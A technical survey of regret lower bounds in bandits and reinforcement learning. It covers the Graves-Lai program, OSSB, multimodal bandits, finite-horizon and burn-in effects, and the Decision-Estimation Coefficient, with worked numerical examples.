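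In their proof for linear bandits, Lattimore and Szepesvári track the margin $\varepsilon$ by which the alternative makes a new arm best. An algorithm that stays with the old arm for half the rounds loses at least $\varepsilon T/2$ under the alternative, so a smaller margin weakens the requirement on the evidence. But the margin enters only through a term of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log T$, which vanishes for fixed $\varepsilon$ as $T$ grows. In the limit, an alternative in which the new arm wins by 0.001 therefore imposes a constraint in the same way as one in which it wins by 0.5. This argument requires the margin to stay fixed as $T$ grows, whereas the gaps in the minimax setting can change with $T$.

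### When a bad decision is worth making

In an unstructured bandit, playing a suboptimal arm gives information only about that arm. Structure changes which arms are worth exploring. Suppose doses lie on a line and the class contains only models whose mean reward rises to a single peak and then falls. Combes and colleagues cite a result that only the two neighbours of the best dose need plays in proportion to $\log T$. Any model in the class that makes a distant dose best while leaving the current best dose's mean unchanged must also raise the mean of every dose in between, including one of these neighbours. Playing the neighbours is therefore enough to detect any such change, so a learner with 100 doses explores only two of them at this rate.

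The way to gather evidence with the least regret can also be to choose a decision the learner already knows is bad. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example in a *linear bandit*, where each arm is a vector $x$ and its mean reward is $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ for an unknown vector $\theta$. The arms can be thought of as treatments, where the coordinates of $x$ are the amounts of ingredients A and B, and the coordinates of $\theta$ are their effects. Suppose A works and B does nothing, so $\theta=(1,0)$, and the doctor can give pure A, $(1,0)$; pure B, $(0,1)$; or a mixture, $(1-\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon)$ with a small $\varepsilon$. The mean rewards are 1, 0 and $1-\varepsilon$.

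The mixture would beat pure A if the effect of B were above $1/2$, so the hardest alternative to rule out has $\theta'$ close to $(1,1/2)$. Pure A gives the same rewards under both. The other two options provide evidence at very different rates, shown here for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and rewards with variance 1:

| Option | Loss per trial | Evidence per trial | Trials needed, divided by $\log T$ | Regret, divided by $\log T$ |
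|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure B | 1 | 0.125 | 8 | 8 |
| Mixture | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 20,000 | 200 |

A trial of pure B loses a hundred times as much as a trial of the mixture but provides 2,500 times as much evidence, so the optimal allocation explores with pure B and never with the mixture. Its regret is $8\log T$ for any sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. If pure B is not available, the regret becomes $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\log T$, so removing the worst treatment multiplies the regret by 25 in this case.

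For linear bandits in general, Lattimore and Szepesvári reduce the infinitely many constraints to one for each losing arm. With $H(\eta)=\sum_x\eta_x\,xx^\top$, the program becomes

$$\min_{\eta\ge0}\ \sum_x\eta_x\Delta_x\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^\top H(\eta)^{-1}x\ \le\ \frac{\Delta_x^2}{2}\ \text{ for every losing arm } x.$$

The quantity $x^\top H(\eta)^{-1}x/\log T$ is the variance of the least-squares estimate of arm $x$'s mean reward after the learner follows the allocation. The constraint therefore requires each gap to be at least $\sqrt{2\log T}$ standard errors, which corresponds to an error probability of roughly $1/T$.

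### Where optimism fails

Optimistic algorithms, of which UCB is the simplest, play the arm with the highest mean reward under the most favourable parameter compatible with the data. This rule does poorly in the treatment example. The data soon rule out pure B as the best treatment, so the algorithm stops using it, even though pure B is still the best source of evidence about the mixture.

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this for optimistic algorithms whose confidence set lies inside the usual ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate of $\theta$, with squared radius $\beta\log T$ for a constant $\beta$, and contains the true parameter throughout with probability at least $1-O(1/T)$. After $N$ trials of pure B, its mean reward under the most favourable parameter in the set is at most $2\sqrt{\beta\log T/N}$. This bound falls to 1 at $N=4\beta\log T$, while the optimistic value of pure A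 stays at or above its true mean of 1. The algorithm therefore tries pure B at most about $4\beta\log T$ times. For the mixture $(1-\varepsilon,\,8\beta\varepsilon)$, however, the optimal allocation needs $128\beta^2\log T$ trials of pure B. With $\beta=2$, the algorithm tries pure B at most about $8\log T$ times, while the optimal allocation needs $512\log T$ trials.

If the algorithm is consistent, it has to get the missing evidence from the mixture, which takes on the order of $\log T/\varepsilon^2$ trials and adds regret of order $\log T/\varepsilon$. This added regret grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while the optimal regret stays at $128\beta^2\log T$. Lattimore and Szepesvári argue that Thompson sampling with a nearly flat Gaussian prior fails for the same reason. Once it has tried pure B on the order of $\log T$ times, it almost never draws a parameter under which pure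 B is best.

Both methods are close to minimax optimal in linear bandits, so worst-case analysis does not reveal the problem. The loss from the mixture is at most $\varepsilon T$, and the smaller of $\varepsilon T$ and $\log T/\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for every $\varepsilon$. This regret is far above the optimum for that model, but within a logarithmic factor of the minimax regret on every model.

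*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations of the instance with the mixture $(1-\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon)$ for several values of $\varepsilon$. Its methods have much lower regret than the standard optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling, and one of them does about as well as information-directed sampling, which is asymptotically optimal. Both approaches compare an arm's squared estimated gap with the information it provides, so they can keep playing an inferior arm that provides a lot of information.

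### Following the allocation: OSSB

Since optimism can miss the limit, Combes and colleagues built an algorithm that follows the program itself. Optimal Sampling for Structured Bandits (OSSB) does not know the true means, so it uses the observed averages in their place. In round $t$ it solves the program for these averages, which gives a target of $\hat\eta_x\log t$ plays for each arm $x$. It then chooses among three actions, with two small tuning parameters $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$:

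- If every arm has reached $1+\gamma$ times its target, OSSB plays the arm with the highest average (exploitation).
- If some arm is short of that, OSSB counts the rounds so far in which it did not exploit. When the least-played arm has had at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that number of plays, OSSB plays it (estimation).
- In the remaining case, OSSB plays the arm with the fewest plays relative to its target (exploration).

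The estimation rule protects against a few unlucky early rewards, which can make the program assign a target of nearly zero to an arm that matters. Without further plays of that arm, its average would never be corrected.

Combes and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian or 0-1 rewards, OSSB's regret divided by $\log T$ is, in the limit, at most the Graves-Lai coefficient times a factor that tends to 1 as $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ go to zero. The result requires a unique best arm and a unique solution to the program. Much of the proof shows that this solution varies continuously with the means, so a small error in the averages causes only a small error in the targets.

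In the finite-time version of the bound, the coefficient of $\log T$ contains an excess proportional to $\varepsilon$, and a term that does not grow with $T$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore improves the limit, but $T$ must be larger before that limit becomes relevant, a drawback that *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) also notes.

Combes and colleagues set both parameters to zero in their experiments, a case this bound does not cover. They simulated linear bandits with 81 arms in three dimensions, using ten randomly drawn parameter vectors and 100 runs for each. OSSB had lower average regret than a version of UCB for linear bandits, Thompson sampling, and the asymptotically optimal algorithm that Lattimore and Szepesvári had proposed. Lattimore and Szepesvári called their algorithm "extraordinarily naive", although it attains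 the same limit as OSSB. It estimates the gaps in a short warm-up, solves the program once, and falls back on ordinary UCB if later data contradict the estimates.

### Solving the program in a structured class

OSSB requires the learner to solve the program repeatedly as its estimates change. The program has one variable for each decision but usually infinitely many constraints, one for each alternative. The solution has a closed form for unstructured arms and for arms whose means have a single peak. For Lipschitz bandits, where nearby arms must have similar means, the program is a finite linear program with one constraint per suboptimal arm. Combes and colleagues warn that in general it can be hard to solve in reasonable time.

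Réveillard and Combes (2025), in *Multimodal Bandits*, solve the Graves-Lai program for a class of bandits that makes it hard. The arms are the nodes of a tree, which may be a simple line, and the learner knows that at most $m$ of them are *modes*, meaning arms with a higher mean than all their neighbours. Such a class can describe a product that sells well at several separate prices. The hard step is finding the confusing model that a given allocation provides the least evidence against. The set of confusing models is neither convex nor connected. Splitting it into convex pieces that standard methods could search would take more than 100,000 pieces for a line of 100 arms with five modes.

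In an example from Réveillard and Combes, five Gaussian arms on a line have means 1, 2, 4, 2 and 3, so arm 3 is best and arms 3 and 5 are the modes. The class allows no more than two modes, and the allocation is 0.01, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 1. This allocation gives evidence of 0.5 against any alternative that raises arm 2, 4 or 5 alone to a mean of 4. Arm 1 has hardly any plays, so raising it to 4 adds only 0.045, but this creates a third mode. Moving arms 4 and 5 to a common mean of 2.8 removes the mode at arm 5 and adds another 0.1. The resulting alternative has means 4, 2, 4, 2.8 and 2.8. It changes three arms at once, one of them far from any mode, and the allocation fails to rule it out because the total evidence against it is only 0.145.

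Réveillard and Combes make the search manageable by proving that the hardest alternative has modes only at the nominal model's modes and the newly raised arm. If the nominal model already has all $m$ modes and the raised arm is neither a mode nor next to one, some old mode other than the best arm must disappear. Their algorithm tries each combination of a raised arm and a removed mode. For each combination, it restricts the means to a grid of $n$ values and works through the tree from the leaves to the root, storing the least evidence attainable in each branch. An outer loop then adjusts the allocation, adding plays where the evidence against the latest alternative is too small. With $K$ arms and $t$ steps of the outer loop, an improved version takes time proportional to $Knt$, and its error shrinks like $1/n+1/\sqrt t$.

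A simpler approach would explore only the modes and their neighbours. This is optimal with one mode, but Réveillard and Combes prove that with several modes its regret can exceed the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. Such a learner rarely plays distant arms, so it has to establish that each inferior mode is higher than its neighbours. Otherwise, that arm might not be a mode, and there could be one elsewhere instead. If a mode has a gap of 1 and its neighbour is lower by only 0.01, establishing this adds at least $20{,}000\log T$ to the regret. An algorithm that ignores the structure incurs only $2\log T$ from the same mode. The result contradicts an earlier claim that IMED-MB, which explores locally, is asymptotically optimal. Local exploration stays within a constant factor of the optimum only when every mode is clearly higher than its neighbours.

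In simulations on a tree of seven arms with two modes, over 10,000 rounds and 500 runs, OSSB with the multimodal program had lower regret than OSSB with the program for unstructured arms, whether the modes were sharp or nearly flat. To save computation, Réveillard and Combes solved the program only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, 14 times per run.

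## What each guarantee says at a finite horizon

Suppose a learner has ten arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1, and nine of them have means 0.1 below the best. Each inferior arm adds $2/0.1=20$ to the Graves-Lai coefficient, so the lowest regret a consistent algorithm can achieve is asymptotically $180\log T$. The table compares this expression with $0.1T$, the regret from playing an inferior arm in every round, and with the minimax rate $\sqrt{10T}$, without its constant.

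| Rounds $T$ | $0.1T$ | $\sqrt{10T}$ | $180\log T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,243 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 1,658 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,072 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 2,487 |

At 10,000 rounds, the asymptotic expression $180\log T$ is 1,658, although no algorithm can lose more than 1,000 on this model. This happens because the optimal allocation requires $2\log T/0.1^2\approx 1{,}842$ plays of each inferior arm, or about 16,600 for all nine, which is more than the horizon allows. These plays first fit at about 17,600 rounds, where $180\log T$ falls below $0.1T$, and even then no round remains for the best arm. Until about 19,800 rounds, $180\log T$ is also larger than $0.09T$, the loss from picking arms at random.

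The expression falls below $\sqrt{10T}$ only after about 570,000 rounds. That figure is sensitive to the constant that the rate omits. If the constant is 2, the expression falls below $2\sqrt{10T}$ after about 109,000 rounds.

A crude algorithm has much lower regret than 1,658. It plays every arm 600 times and then stays with the one that has the highest average. The 5,400 plays of inferior arms add 540 to the regret. Each inferior arm has about a 4.2 per cent chance of a higher average than the best arm, so the algorithm commits to a wrong arm with probability at most 37.5 per cent. The remaining 4,000 rounds therefore add at most 150 on average, for a total expected regret of at most 690. This does not contradict the Lai-Robbins bound, which constrains regret only as $T$ goes to infinity.

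### A lower bound without the limit

The Lai-Robbins proof requires $\log T$ units of evidence because, in the limit, a consistent algorithm almost never neglects an arm that is best. A version for fixed $T$ uses the algorithm's actual regret instead. Let $M'$ raise an inferior arm $j$ from 0.1 below the best arm to 0.1 above it, and write $R$ and $R'$ for the regret on the true model $M$ and on $M'$. Balsubramani restates a textbook bound that in this case becomes

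$$\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(j)\,\|\,M'(j))\ \ge\ \log\frac{0.1\,T}{4(R+R')}.$$

The numerator is the loss from playing a wrong arm in every round. If the regret on both models grows like $\log T$, the right-hand side is $\log T$ minus a term of order $\log\log T$, which recovers the asymptotic requirement. But at 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is positive only if $R+R'$ is below 250.

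Suppose that regret over a million rounds is at most $\sqrt{10T}\approx 3{,}162$ on both models. The right-hand side is then about 1.4, whereas $\log T$ is 13.8. The divergence is $0.2^2/2=0.02$, so the bound guarantees only that each inferior arm is played at least 69 times and that regret is at least 62. The asymptotic expression is 2,487, forty times as much. Neither formula determines the minimum regret for such an algorithm, which could lie anywhere in a wide range.

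### Why regret starts out linear

In the first rounds, a learner cannot yet tell the arms apart, so it plays them about equally often and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Garivier and colleagues proved this widely held belief for every bandit, not only for specially chosen hard ones. They assume that on every model the algorithm plays each optimal arm at least $T/A$ times in expectation, as random play would. This excludes a learner that always plays arm 1. They report that UCB, KL-UCB, Thompson sampling and every other good strategy they could think of satisfy their conditions.

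The proof reuses the change of measure behind the Lai-Robbins bound. Take an inferior arm $j$ that gets fewer than its equal share $T/A$ of plays, and a model $M'$ that raises this arm just above the best one. Under $M'$, the arm must get at least $T/A$ plays. The algorithm can treat the arm differently on the two models only if it has evidence that separates them, and fewer than $T/A$ plays supply little. Let $D$ be the smallest divergence by which the class allows arm $j$ to become best. A sharpened form of Pinsker's inequality then gives

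$$\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]\ \ge\ \frac{T}{A}\Big(1-\sqrt{2TD}\Big).$$

In the ten-arm example $D=0.005$, so the bound guarantees at least half of an equal share only for the first 25 rounds, and nothing after 100. These periods are too short, because finding the best arm should take longer when there are more arms. The bound accounts for evidence from $T/A$ plays of the arm but compares the result with a small share, $1/A$, whose changes are easy to detect.

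A second theorem restores the dependence on $A$ by treating all inferior arms together. It compares the model with one in which every arm has the distribution of the worst arm. An algorithm that treats identical optimal arms alike plays each arm $T/A$ times there, so it gathers little evidence about the one arm that differs in the real model. The proof also assumes that lowering the inferior arms never makes the algorithm play the best ones less. With a single best arm and equally bad inferior ones, as in the example, the expected total number of inferior plays is at least

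$$T\left(1-\frac1A-\frac{\sqrt{2TD}}{A}-\frac{2TD}{A}\right).$$

At 250 rounds this is about 123 plays, so the regret is at least 12. Random play would lose 22.5 in the same time, while $180\log T$ is 994. The theorem is informative up to a horizon that grows like $A/D$, which for Gaussian arms is of order $A/\Delta^2$. This is also the horizon at which a gap of $\Delta$ is hardest in the minimax sense.

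Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on two arms with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.49. Their first bound covers about 625 rounds for this pair, and during those rounds the worse arm received between a quarter and a half of the plays, as the bound requires. They observed that the phase in which regret grows linearly probably lasts longer than their theorem guarantees.

A transition follows the linear phase, as the learner begins to detect differences between arms. In the logarithmic phase that comes next, new plays only confirm its existing estimates. Garivier and colleagues warn that applications may never reach this last phase, especially with many arms. In their simulation with six arms whose success probabilities range from 0.005 to 0.05, Thompson sampling's regret stays well below the asymptotic "lower bound".

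For large $T$, they prove a lower bound on the plays of each inferior arm of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]\ \ge\ \frac{\log T}{D}-O(\log\log T),$$

for algorithms that play inferior arms at most $C\log T/\Delta^2$ times on every model in the class, where $C$ is a constant. The subtracted term is not an artefact of the proof, since for rewards with bounded support an existing algorithm has a correction of the same order.

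The theorem gives the correct form of the correction, but its explicit constants are too large to give a usable number at any realistic horizon. The proof keeps the alternative at a margin of $(\log T)^{-4}$ above the best arm, which introduces a factor of $(\log T)^9$ into the correction. Balsubramani notes that the bound is positive only when $T>2AC(\log T)^9$. This threshold is $6.7\times10^{13}$ rounds even if $AC=1$. In the ten-arm example, the Lai-Robbins bound requires $C$ to be at least 2, which raises the threshold to about $4\times10^{15}$.

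### Regret below the limit on film ratings

Balsubramani used the same ten MovieLens films to measure how far real algorithms are from the asymptotic limit. In one version, the reward for playing a film is 1 if a randomly drawn user rated it four stars or more, and 0 otherwise. *Star Wars* is the best arm, with a mean of 0.859, and the worst film has a mean of 0.406. In the other version, the reward is the rescaled star rating. Each algorithm ran 2,000 times, for 20,000 rounds each time.

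On the first version, KL-UCB, Thompson sampling and IMED are asymptotically optimal. At 20,000 rounds, their regret was between 53 and 81 per cent of the Lai-Robbins limit, the coefficient times $\log T$. On the star ratings, the regret of IMED and NPTS, a variant of Thompson sampling that does not assume a particular shape for the reward distribution, was 61 to 66 per cent of the limit. The asymptotically optimal algorithms stayed below the limit at every horizon tested. On the first version, the regret of UCB1, which is not asymptotically optimal, was about four times the limit.

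On the star ratings, the regret of KL-UCB and Thompson sampling at 20,000 rounds was 1.5 to 2.4 times the limit, below the factor of 3.1 that it eventually reaches.

Balsubramani then split the difference between measured regret and limit into one term for each step of the Lai-Robbins proof. The terms add up exactly. For the asymptotically optimal algorithms, with alternatives that make an inferior film best by 0.02, they are:

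| Step of the proof | Effect on regret divided by the limit |
|---|---|
| Reduce the whole history to the fraction of rounds spent on one arm | +0.54 to +0.98 |
| Replace the divergence between two coins by a simpler expression | +0.06 to +0.07 |
| Use an alternative with a margin of 0.02 instead of the closest one | −0.24 to −0.36 |
| Replace the algorithm's behaviour on the alternative by consistency, and let $T$ go to infinity | −0.77 to −0.87 |

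The last row accounts for the regret below the limit. For these algorithms, it is larger than the whole shortfall, and the first two rows partly offset it. Because consistency is defined in the limit, nobody can measure the two parts of this step separately.

A rough calculation shows why this step is so inaccurate at $T=20{,}000$ rounds. The proof contains $\log(T/n)$, where $n$ is the number of rounds the algorithm spends away from the raised film when that film is best. Consistency lets the proof replace this with $\log T\approx 9.9$, which would be accurate if $n$ were about 1. But the raised film beats *Star Wars* by only 0.02, and it takes about 550 plays of *Star Wars* to gather one unit of evidence for such a difference. With $n=550$, the logarithm is about 3.6.

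The sizes of the terms depend on the alternative. With larger margins, the first and third rows grow by nearly equal amounts and the last row shrinks to between −0.55 and −0.75, but the asymptotic requirement is still too high in every case.

Lower bounds that hold at finite $T$, by contrast, can be far too low. Balsubramani applied the inequality that Garivier and colleagues use, with each algorithm's own behaviour on the alternatives, and the resulting bound accounted for only 16 to 37 per cent of the plays that the asymptotically optimal algorithms made. The bound with $R+R'$ did worse in a test over 3,000 rounds on simplified problems, in which the learner knows the best film's mean and has only one other film to learn about. Across all margins, it accounted for at most 7 per cent of KL-UCB's plays of that other film and 27 per cent of Thompson sampling's.

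Reinforcement learning gives more extreme cases. One of Balsubramani's test problems is an economic model of when to replace a city bus's engine, fitted to data from a real fleet. The best policy replaces the engine at 375,000 miles. A fixed policy that replaces it 25,000 miles too late has less regret than the asymptotic limit for the first 790,000 rounds. At a million rounds, IMED-RL, a version of IMED for such problems, had found the right mileage in all 500 runs, and its regret was 28 per cent of the limit. The optimistic algorithm UCRL2 had regret of 4.87 times the limit because it never replaced an engine before it was forced to. Its confidence bounds would continue to make a worn engine look worth keeping for about a billion rounds.

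### Burn-in of minimax bounds

Minimax guarantees hold for every $T$ in principle, but many of them match the optimal rate only after a *burn-in*, the number of rounds it takes for the bound's leading term to become the largest term. The burn-in is short in the multi-armed bandit but long in reinforcement learning, where a learner has to estimate how the environment moves between states.

UCB-VI is a standard example. It applies the optimism of UCB to a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which the learner repeats episodes of $H$ steps and collects a reward between 0 and 1 in each step. If the transition probabilities may differ between steps, its regret over $K$ episodes is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

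$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^3.$$

The first term is the minimax rate. The second does not grow with $K$, but it is larger than the first until $K$ reaches $S^3AH^3$, which is 40 million episodes with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. A learner cannot lose more than $H$ per episode, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below $HK$. In this example, the leading term alone would fall below $HK$ after about 1,000 episodes, but the whole bound does so only after just over 200,000.

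Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write that much of the earlier theory could establish optimal guarantees only when the sample size was enormous. For episodic problems, this limitation came from the methods rather than the problem itself. They present MVP, an improved algorithm that first estimates a model, and report that algorithms of this type are now optimal even when data are scarcest.

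Without episodes, part of the burn-in is unavoidable. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies a learner that acts in one endless run and compares its reward with the best long-term average. The difficulty depends on the *bias span* $h$, the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make. The minimax rate is $\sqrt{hSAT}$. Until this paper, the only computationally efficient algorithm known to attain it was PMEVI-DT, whose bound has a second term that grows like $T^{9/20}$. Because this is almost as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, the leading term dominates only after $h^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ rounds. For ten states, two actions and a bias span of 10, that is about $10^{56}$ rounds.

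Zamir and colleagues reduce the burn-in to $hS^3A$ if the learner knows $h$, and to $h^2S^3A$ if it does not. In the same example these are 20,000 and 200,000 rounds. They also prove lower bounds on the terms that come after the leading one:

- If the learner knows $h$, these terms must grow at least in proportion to $h$ and to $A$.
- If it does not, no algorithm can make them smaller than $h^2SA$.

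The second result also limits the burn-in. An algorithm that reached the minimax rate after $f$ rounds would have extra terms of at most about $f$, because it can lose at most 1 in each of those rounds. Its burn-in must therefore be at least $h^2SA$, or 2,000 rounds in the example. The formula $\sqrt{hSAT}$ already falls below the trivial loss $T$ after $hSA=200$ rounds. For horizons between these two values, the formula gives a lower regret than any algorithm can guarantee without knowing $h$.

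### Classes with no useful minimax bound

If $h$ is unbounded, the class contains models whose difficulty grows with any horizon, and a burn-in that depends on $h$ has no upper limit. The bandits with hidden states in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* are a simple example. Each arm moves through states that the learner cannot observe, and the learner does not know how many there are. The learner is compared with always playing the best single arm. In one of the paper's examples, the learner can see an arm's long-run average only after playing it more than $n$ times in a row, where $n$ can be any number.

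Minimax regret can be proportional to $T$ when an arm pays only after many consecutive plays. Suppose that arm 2 always pays 1/3. In model $M$, arm 1 always pays 0. In model $M'$, arm 1 pays 0 for the first $T/10$ consecutive plays and 2/3 from then on, and the count restarts whenever the learner leaves the arm. The learner can tell the models apart only by playing arm 1 for $T/10$ rounds without a break. Let $p$ be the probability that it does so under $M$. This loses $T/30$, so its regret on $M$ is at least $pT/30$. Under $M'$, the learner fails to complete such a run with probability $1-p$. It then earns at most $T/3$, while playing arm 1 throughout would have earned $0.6T$, so its regret on $M'$ is at least $(1-p)(0.6T - T/3)$. For any $p$, the regret on one of the two models is at least about $0.03T$.

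Instance-dependent guarantees remain possible because $n$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, so a learner that stays with each arm for longer and longer stretches eventually exceeds any particular $n$. The paper's algorithm, UCB-NOM, attains regret only slightly above $\log T$ on each model. The paper proves that this small excess is unavoidable, because without prior knowledge, every algorithm that rarely switches arms has regret that grows faster than $\log T$ on every bandit in the class. These guarantees give little assurance to a learner with a million rounds, since it cannot know whether its $n$ is ten or a hundred thousand.

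Both kinds of guarantee are restored if the learner knows in advance a limit on the bias, which measures how much total reward an arm's starting state can gain or lose. In the example, arm 1 loses 2/3 in each of its first $n$ plays, so its bias grows in proportion to $n$, and a limit on the bias also limits $n$. With this knowledge, UCB-NOM has regret of order $\log T$ on each model and of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound depends on the number of hidden states.

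## Why regret is charged under nature's model

The Decision-Estimation Coefficient (DEC) measures difficulty at horizons too short for the learner to rule out every alternative. Foster and colleagues define it for a nominal model $\bar M$ and a number $\gamma>0$ as

$$\mathsf{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{p}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \sum_\pi p_\pi\Big[\Delta^M(\pi)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

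The learner chooses probabilities $p_\pi$ for its decisions, and nature sees them and picks a model $M$ from the class. The learner's loss is its expected regret under $M$, minus $\gamma$ times the expected squared Hellinger distance between $M$ and the nominal model $\bar M$. This distance measures how much the learner's decisions help tell the two models apart. Nature therefore does best by picking a model under which those decisions are poor but the data look as if they came from $\bar M$. The DEC of a class is the largest value of this game over all nominal models.

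### Two games side by side

Foster and colleagues bring the Graves-Lai program into the same form by replacing its constraint with a penalty:

$$\inf_{\eta\ge0}\ \sup_{M}\ \Big\{\sum_\pi\eta_\pi\,\Delta^{\bar M}(\pi)-\gamma\Big(\sum_\pi\eta_\pi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar M(\pi)\,\|\,M(\pi)\big)-1\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $M$ ranges over the confusing alternatives. For ten Gaussian arms with gaps of 0.1, the value of this game is $\gamma$ when $\gamma\le 180$ and minus infinity when $\gamma$ is larger, so its largest value is 180, the Graves-Lai coefficient.

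| | Penalised Graves-Lai program | DEC |
|---|---|---|
| The learner chooses | Numbers of plays, with any total | Probabilities, which add up to 1 |
| Nature chooses from | Confusing alternatives | The whole class |
| Measure of evidence | KL divergence | Squared Hellinger distance |
| Regret counts under | The nominal model | The model nature picked |

Foster and colleagues regard the last row as the most important difference. The DEC can still count regret under the nominal model, however. When $\bar M$ belongs to the class, nature may pick $\bar M$ itself, and the learner then gets no credit for information and incurs its full nominal regret.

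If the DEC counted regret under $\bar M$ instead of nature's model, the learner could always make the nominal model's best decision and have zero regret, so the DEC would be zero for every class. The Graves-Lai program does count regret under the nominal model, but its constraint forces the learner to gather evidence. That constraint comes from consistency, a condition on what happens as $T$ goes to infinity. In the DEC, the learner's only reason to explore is the regret it would have if its guess were wrong.

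### From the game to an algorithm

An algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D) shows why the regret has to be nature's. In round $t$, E2D forms an estimate $\hat M^t$ of the model from the data so far and solves the DEC game with $\hat M^t$ as the nominal model. It then draws its decision from the resulting probabilities $p^t$. The true model $M^\star$ is one of the models that nature could have picked, so

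$$\sum_\pi p^t_\pi\,\Delta^{M^\star}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathsf{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\hat M^t)+\gamma\sum_\pi p^t_\pi\,D^2_{\mathrm H}\big(M^\star(\pi),\hat M^t(\pi)\big).$$

Summed over all rounds, the regret is at most $T$ times the largest DEC value plus $\gamma$ times the total estimation error. For a finite class, standard estimation methods keep that error at about $\log|\mathcal M|$, however large $T$ is. For the multi-armed bandit, where the DEC is of order $A/\gamma$, Foster and colleagues use a refined version of the argument to prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{AT\log A}$.

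If the game counted regret under $\hat M^t$ instead, the same sum would bound the regret the learner would have had if each successive estimate had been true. Turning this into a bound on the actual regret would require showing that the estimates already rank the decisions almost correctly, and such a ranking requires good data on decisions the learner rarely makes.

### Tied and nearly tied arms

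A simple test of the two measures uses a nominal model with $A$ Gaussian arms, each with mean $1/2$ and variance 1. Every arm is optimal, so the Graves-Lai coefficient is zero, and nominal regret is zero whatever the learner plays.

In the DEC game, nature can respond to the learner's probabilities by raising one arm $i$ by $\Delta$. The learner's regret is then $\Delta(1-p_i)$, and its information is at most $p_i\Delta^2/4$. Both terms favour nature when $p_i$ is small, so nature raises the arm that the learner plays least, just as in the proof of the $\sqrt{AT}$ lower bound. The learner's best answer is to play all arms equally often, which gives a value of at least

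$$\Delta\Big(1-\frac1A\Big)-\frac{\gamma\Delta^2}{4A}.$$

Nature maximises this expression by choosing $\Delta=2(A-1)/\gamma$, which gives a value of $(A-1)^2/(A\gamma)$, close to $A/\gamma$. Setting $T$ times $A/\gamma$ equal to $\gamma$ gives $\gamma=\sqrt{AT}$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{AT}$ and the gap of order $\sqrt{A/T}$, the familiar minimax values.

If the nominal model has one best arm, ahead of the others by $\Delta$, the Graves-Lai coefficient is $2(A-1)/\Delta$. It grows without bound as the gap shrinks, but is zero when the arms tie. The growth occurs because the program requires the learner to identify the best arm even when the others are nearly as good.

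The coefficient therefore has an infinite worst case over the class and equals zero at the tied model, around which the minimax proof is built, and neither value is close to $\sqrt{AT}$.

### Capping the regret

An obvious repair is to remember that a learner with gaps of $\Delta$ cannot lose more than $\Delta T$. Ignoring constants, the regret on a model with gap $\Delta$ is then at most

$$\min\Big\{\Delta T,\ \frac{A\log T}{\Delta}\Big\}.$$

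The two terms are equal at $\Delta=\sqrt{A\log T/T}$, where the bound reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{AT\log T}$, the same rate as UCB1's worst-case bound.

A heuristic argument also removes the extra factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. The lower bound for fixed $T$ has about $\log(\Delta T/R)$ in place of $\log T$, where $R$ is the learner's regret. If $R$ is about $A/\Delta$, the second term becomes $(A/\Delta)\log(T\Delta^2/A)$, whose maximum over $\Delta$ is $(2/e)\sqrt{AT}$. For ordinary bandits, a capped version of the instance-dependent formula therefore recovers the minimax rate.

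This works because the learner can learn how often to play an arm from its ordinary plays of that arm. The formula leaves out any regret from learning in other ways, and in some classes that is all of the regret.

In the extreme case of full information, the learner sees every arm's reward in every round, so playing the best arm also provides evidence against all alternatives. The Graves-Lai coefficient is therefore zero on every model with a unique best arm, and a cap cannot raise it. The minimax regret is still of order $\sqrt T$, because the learner does not know at the start which arm is best. The DEC accounts for this by letting nature raise a rival arm about $1/\gamma$ above the nominal best. Foster and colleagues show that the value of the game is of order $1/\gamma$, independent of $A$. Setting $T/\gamma$ equal to $\gamma$ gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$.

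One could patch the capped formula again by adding $\sqrt T$ to it. The next class shows that this is not enough either.

### One informative arm among many

Wagenmaker and Foster construct a class in which the learner has $A$ ordinary arms with Gaussian rewards and $N$ extra arms that always give zero reward. Each play of an extra arm displays the number of one ordinary arm. For all but one of the extra arms, that number is uniformly random. The remaining extra arm displays the number of the best ordinary arm with probability 0.9, and otherwise a random number. The learner does not know which extra arm this is. In medical terms, the clinic has many diagnostic tests, only one of which works, and a patient who takes a test gets no treatment.

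For a learner that knows which arm is informative, the problem is easy. With ten ordinary arms, each play of the informative arm yields a KL divergence of at least 1.80 against every model with a different best arm, so about $0.56\log T$ plays are enough to rule those models out. Each play adds at most 1 to the regret, so the Graves-Lai coefficient is at most 0.56 on every model in the class, however small the gaps between ordinary arms. For any number of ordinary arms, the coefficient is at most about 2. Capping does not help, because the coefficient is already small.

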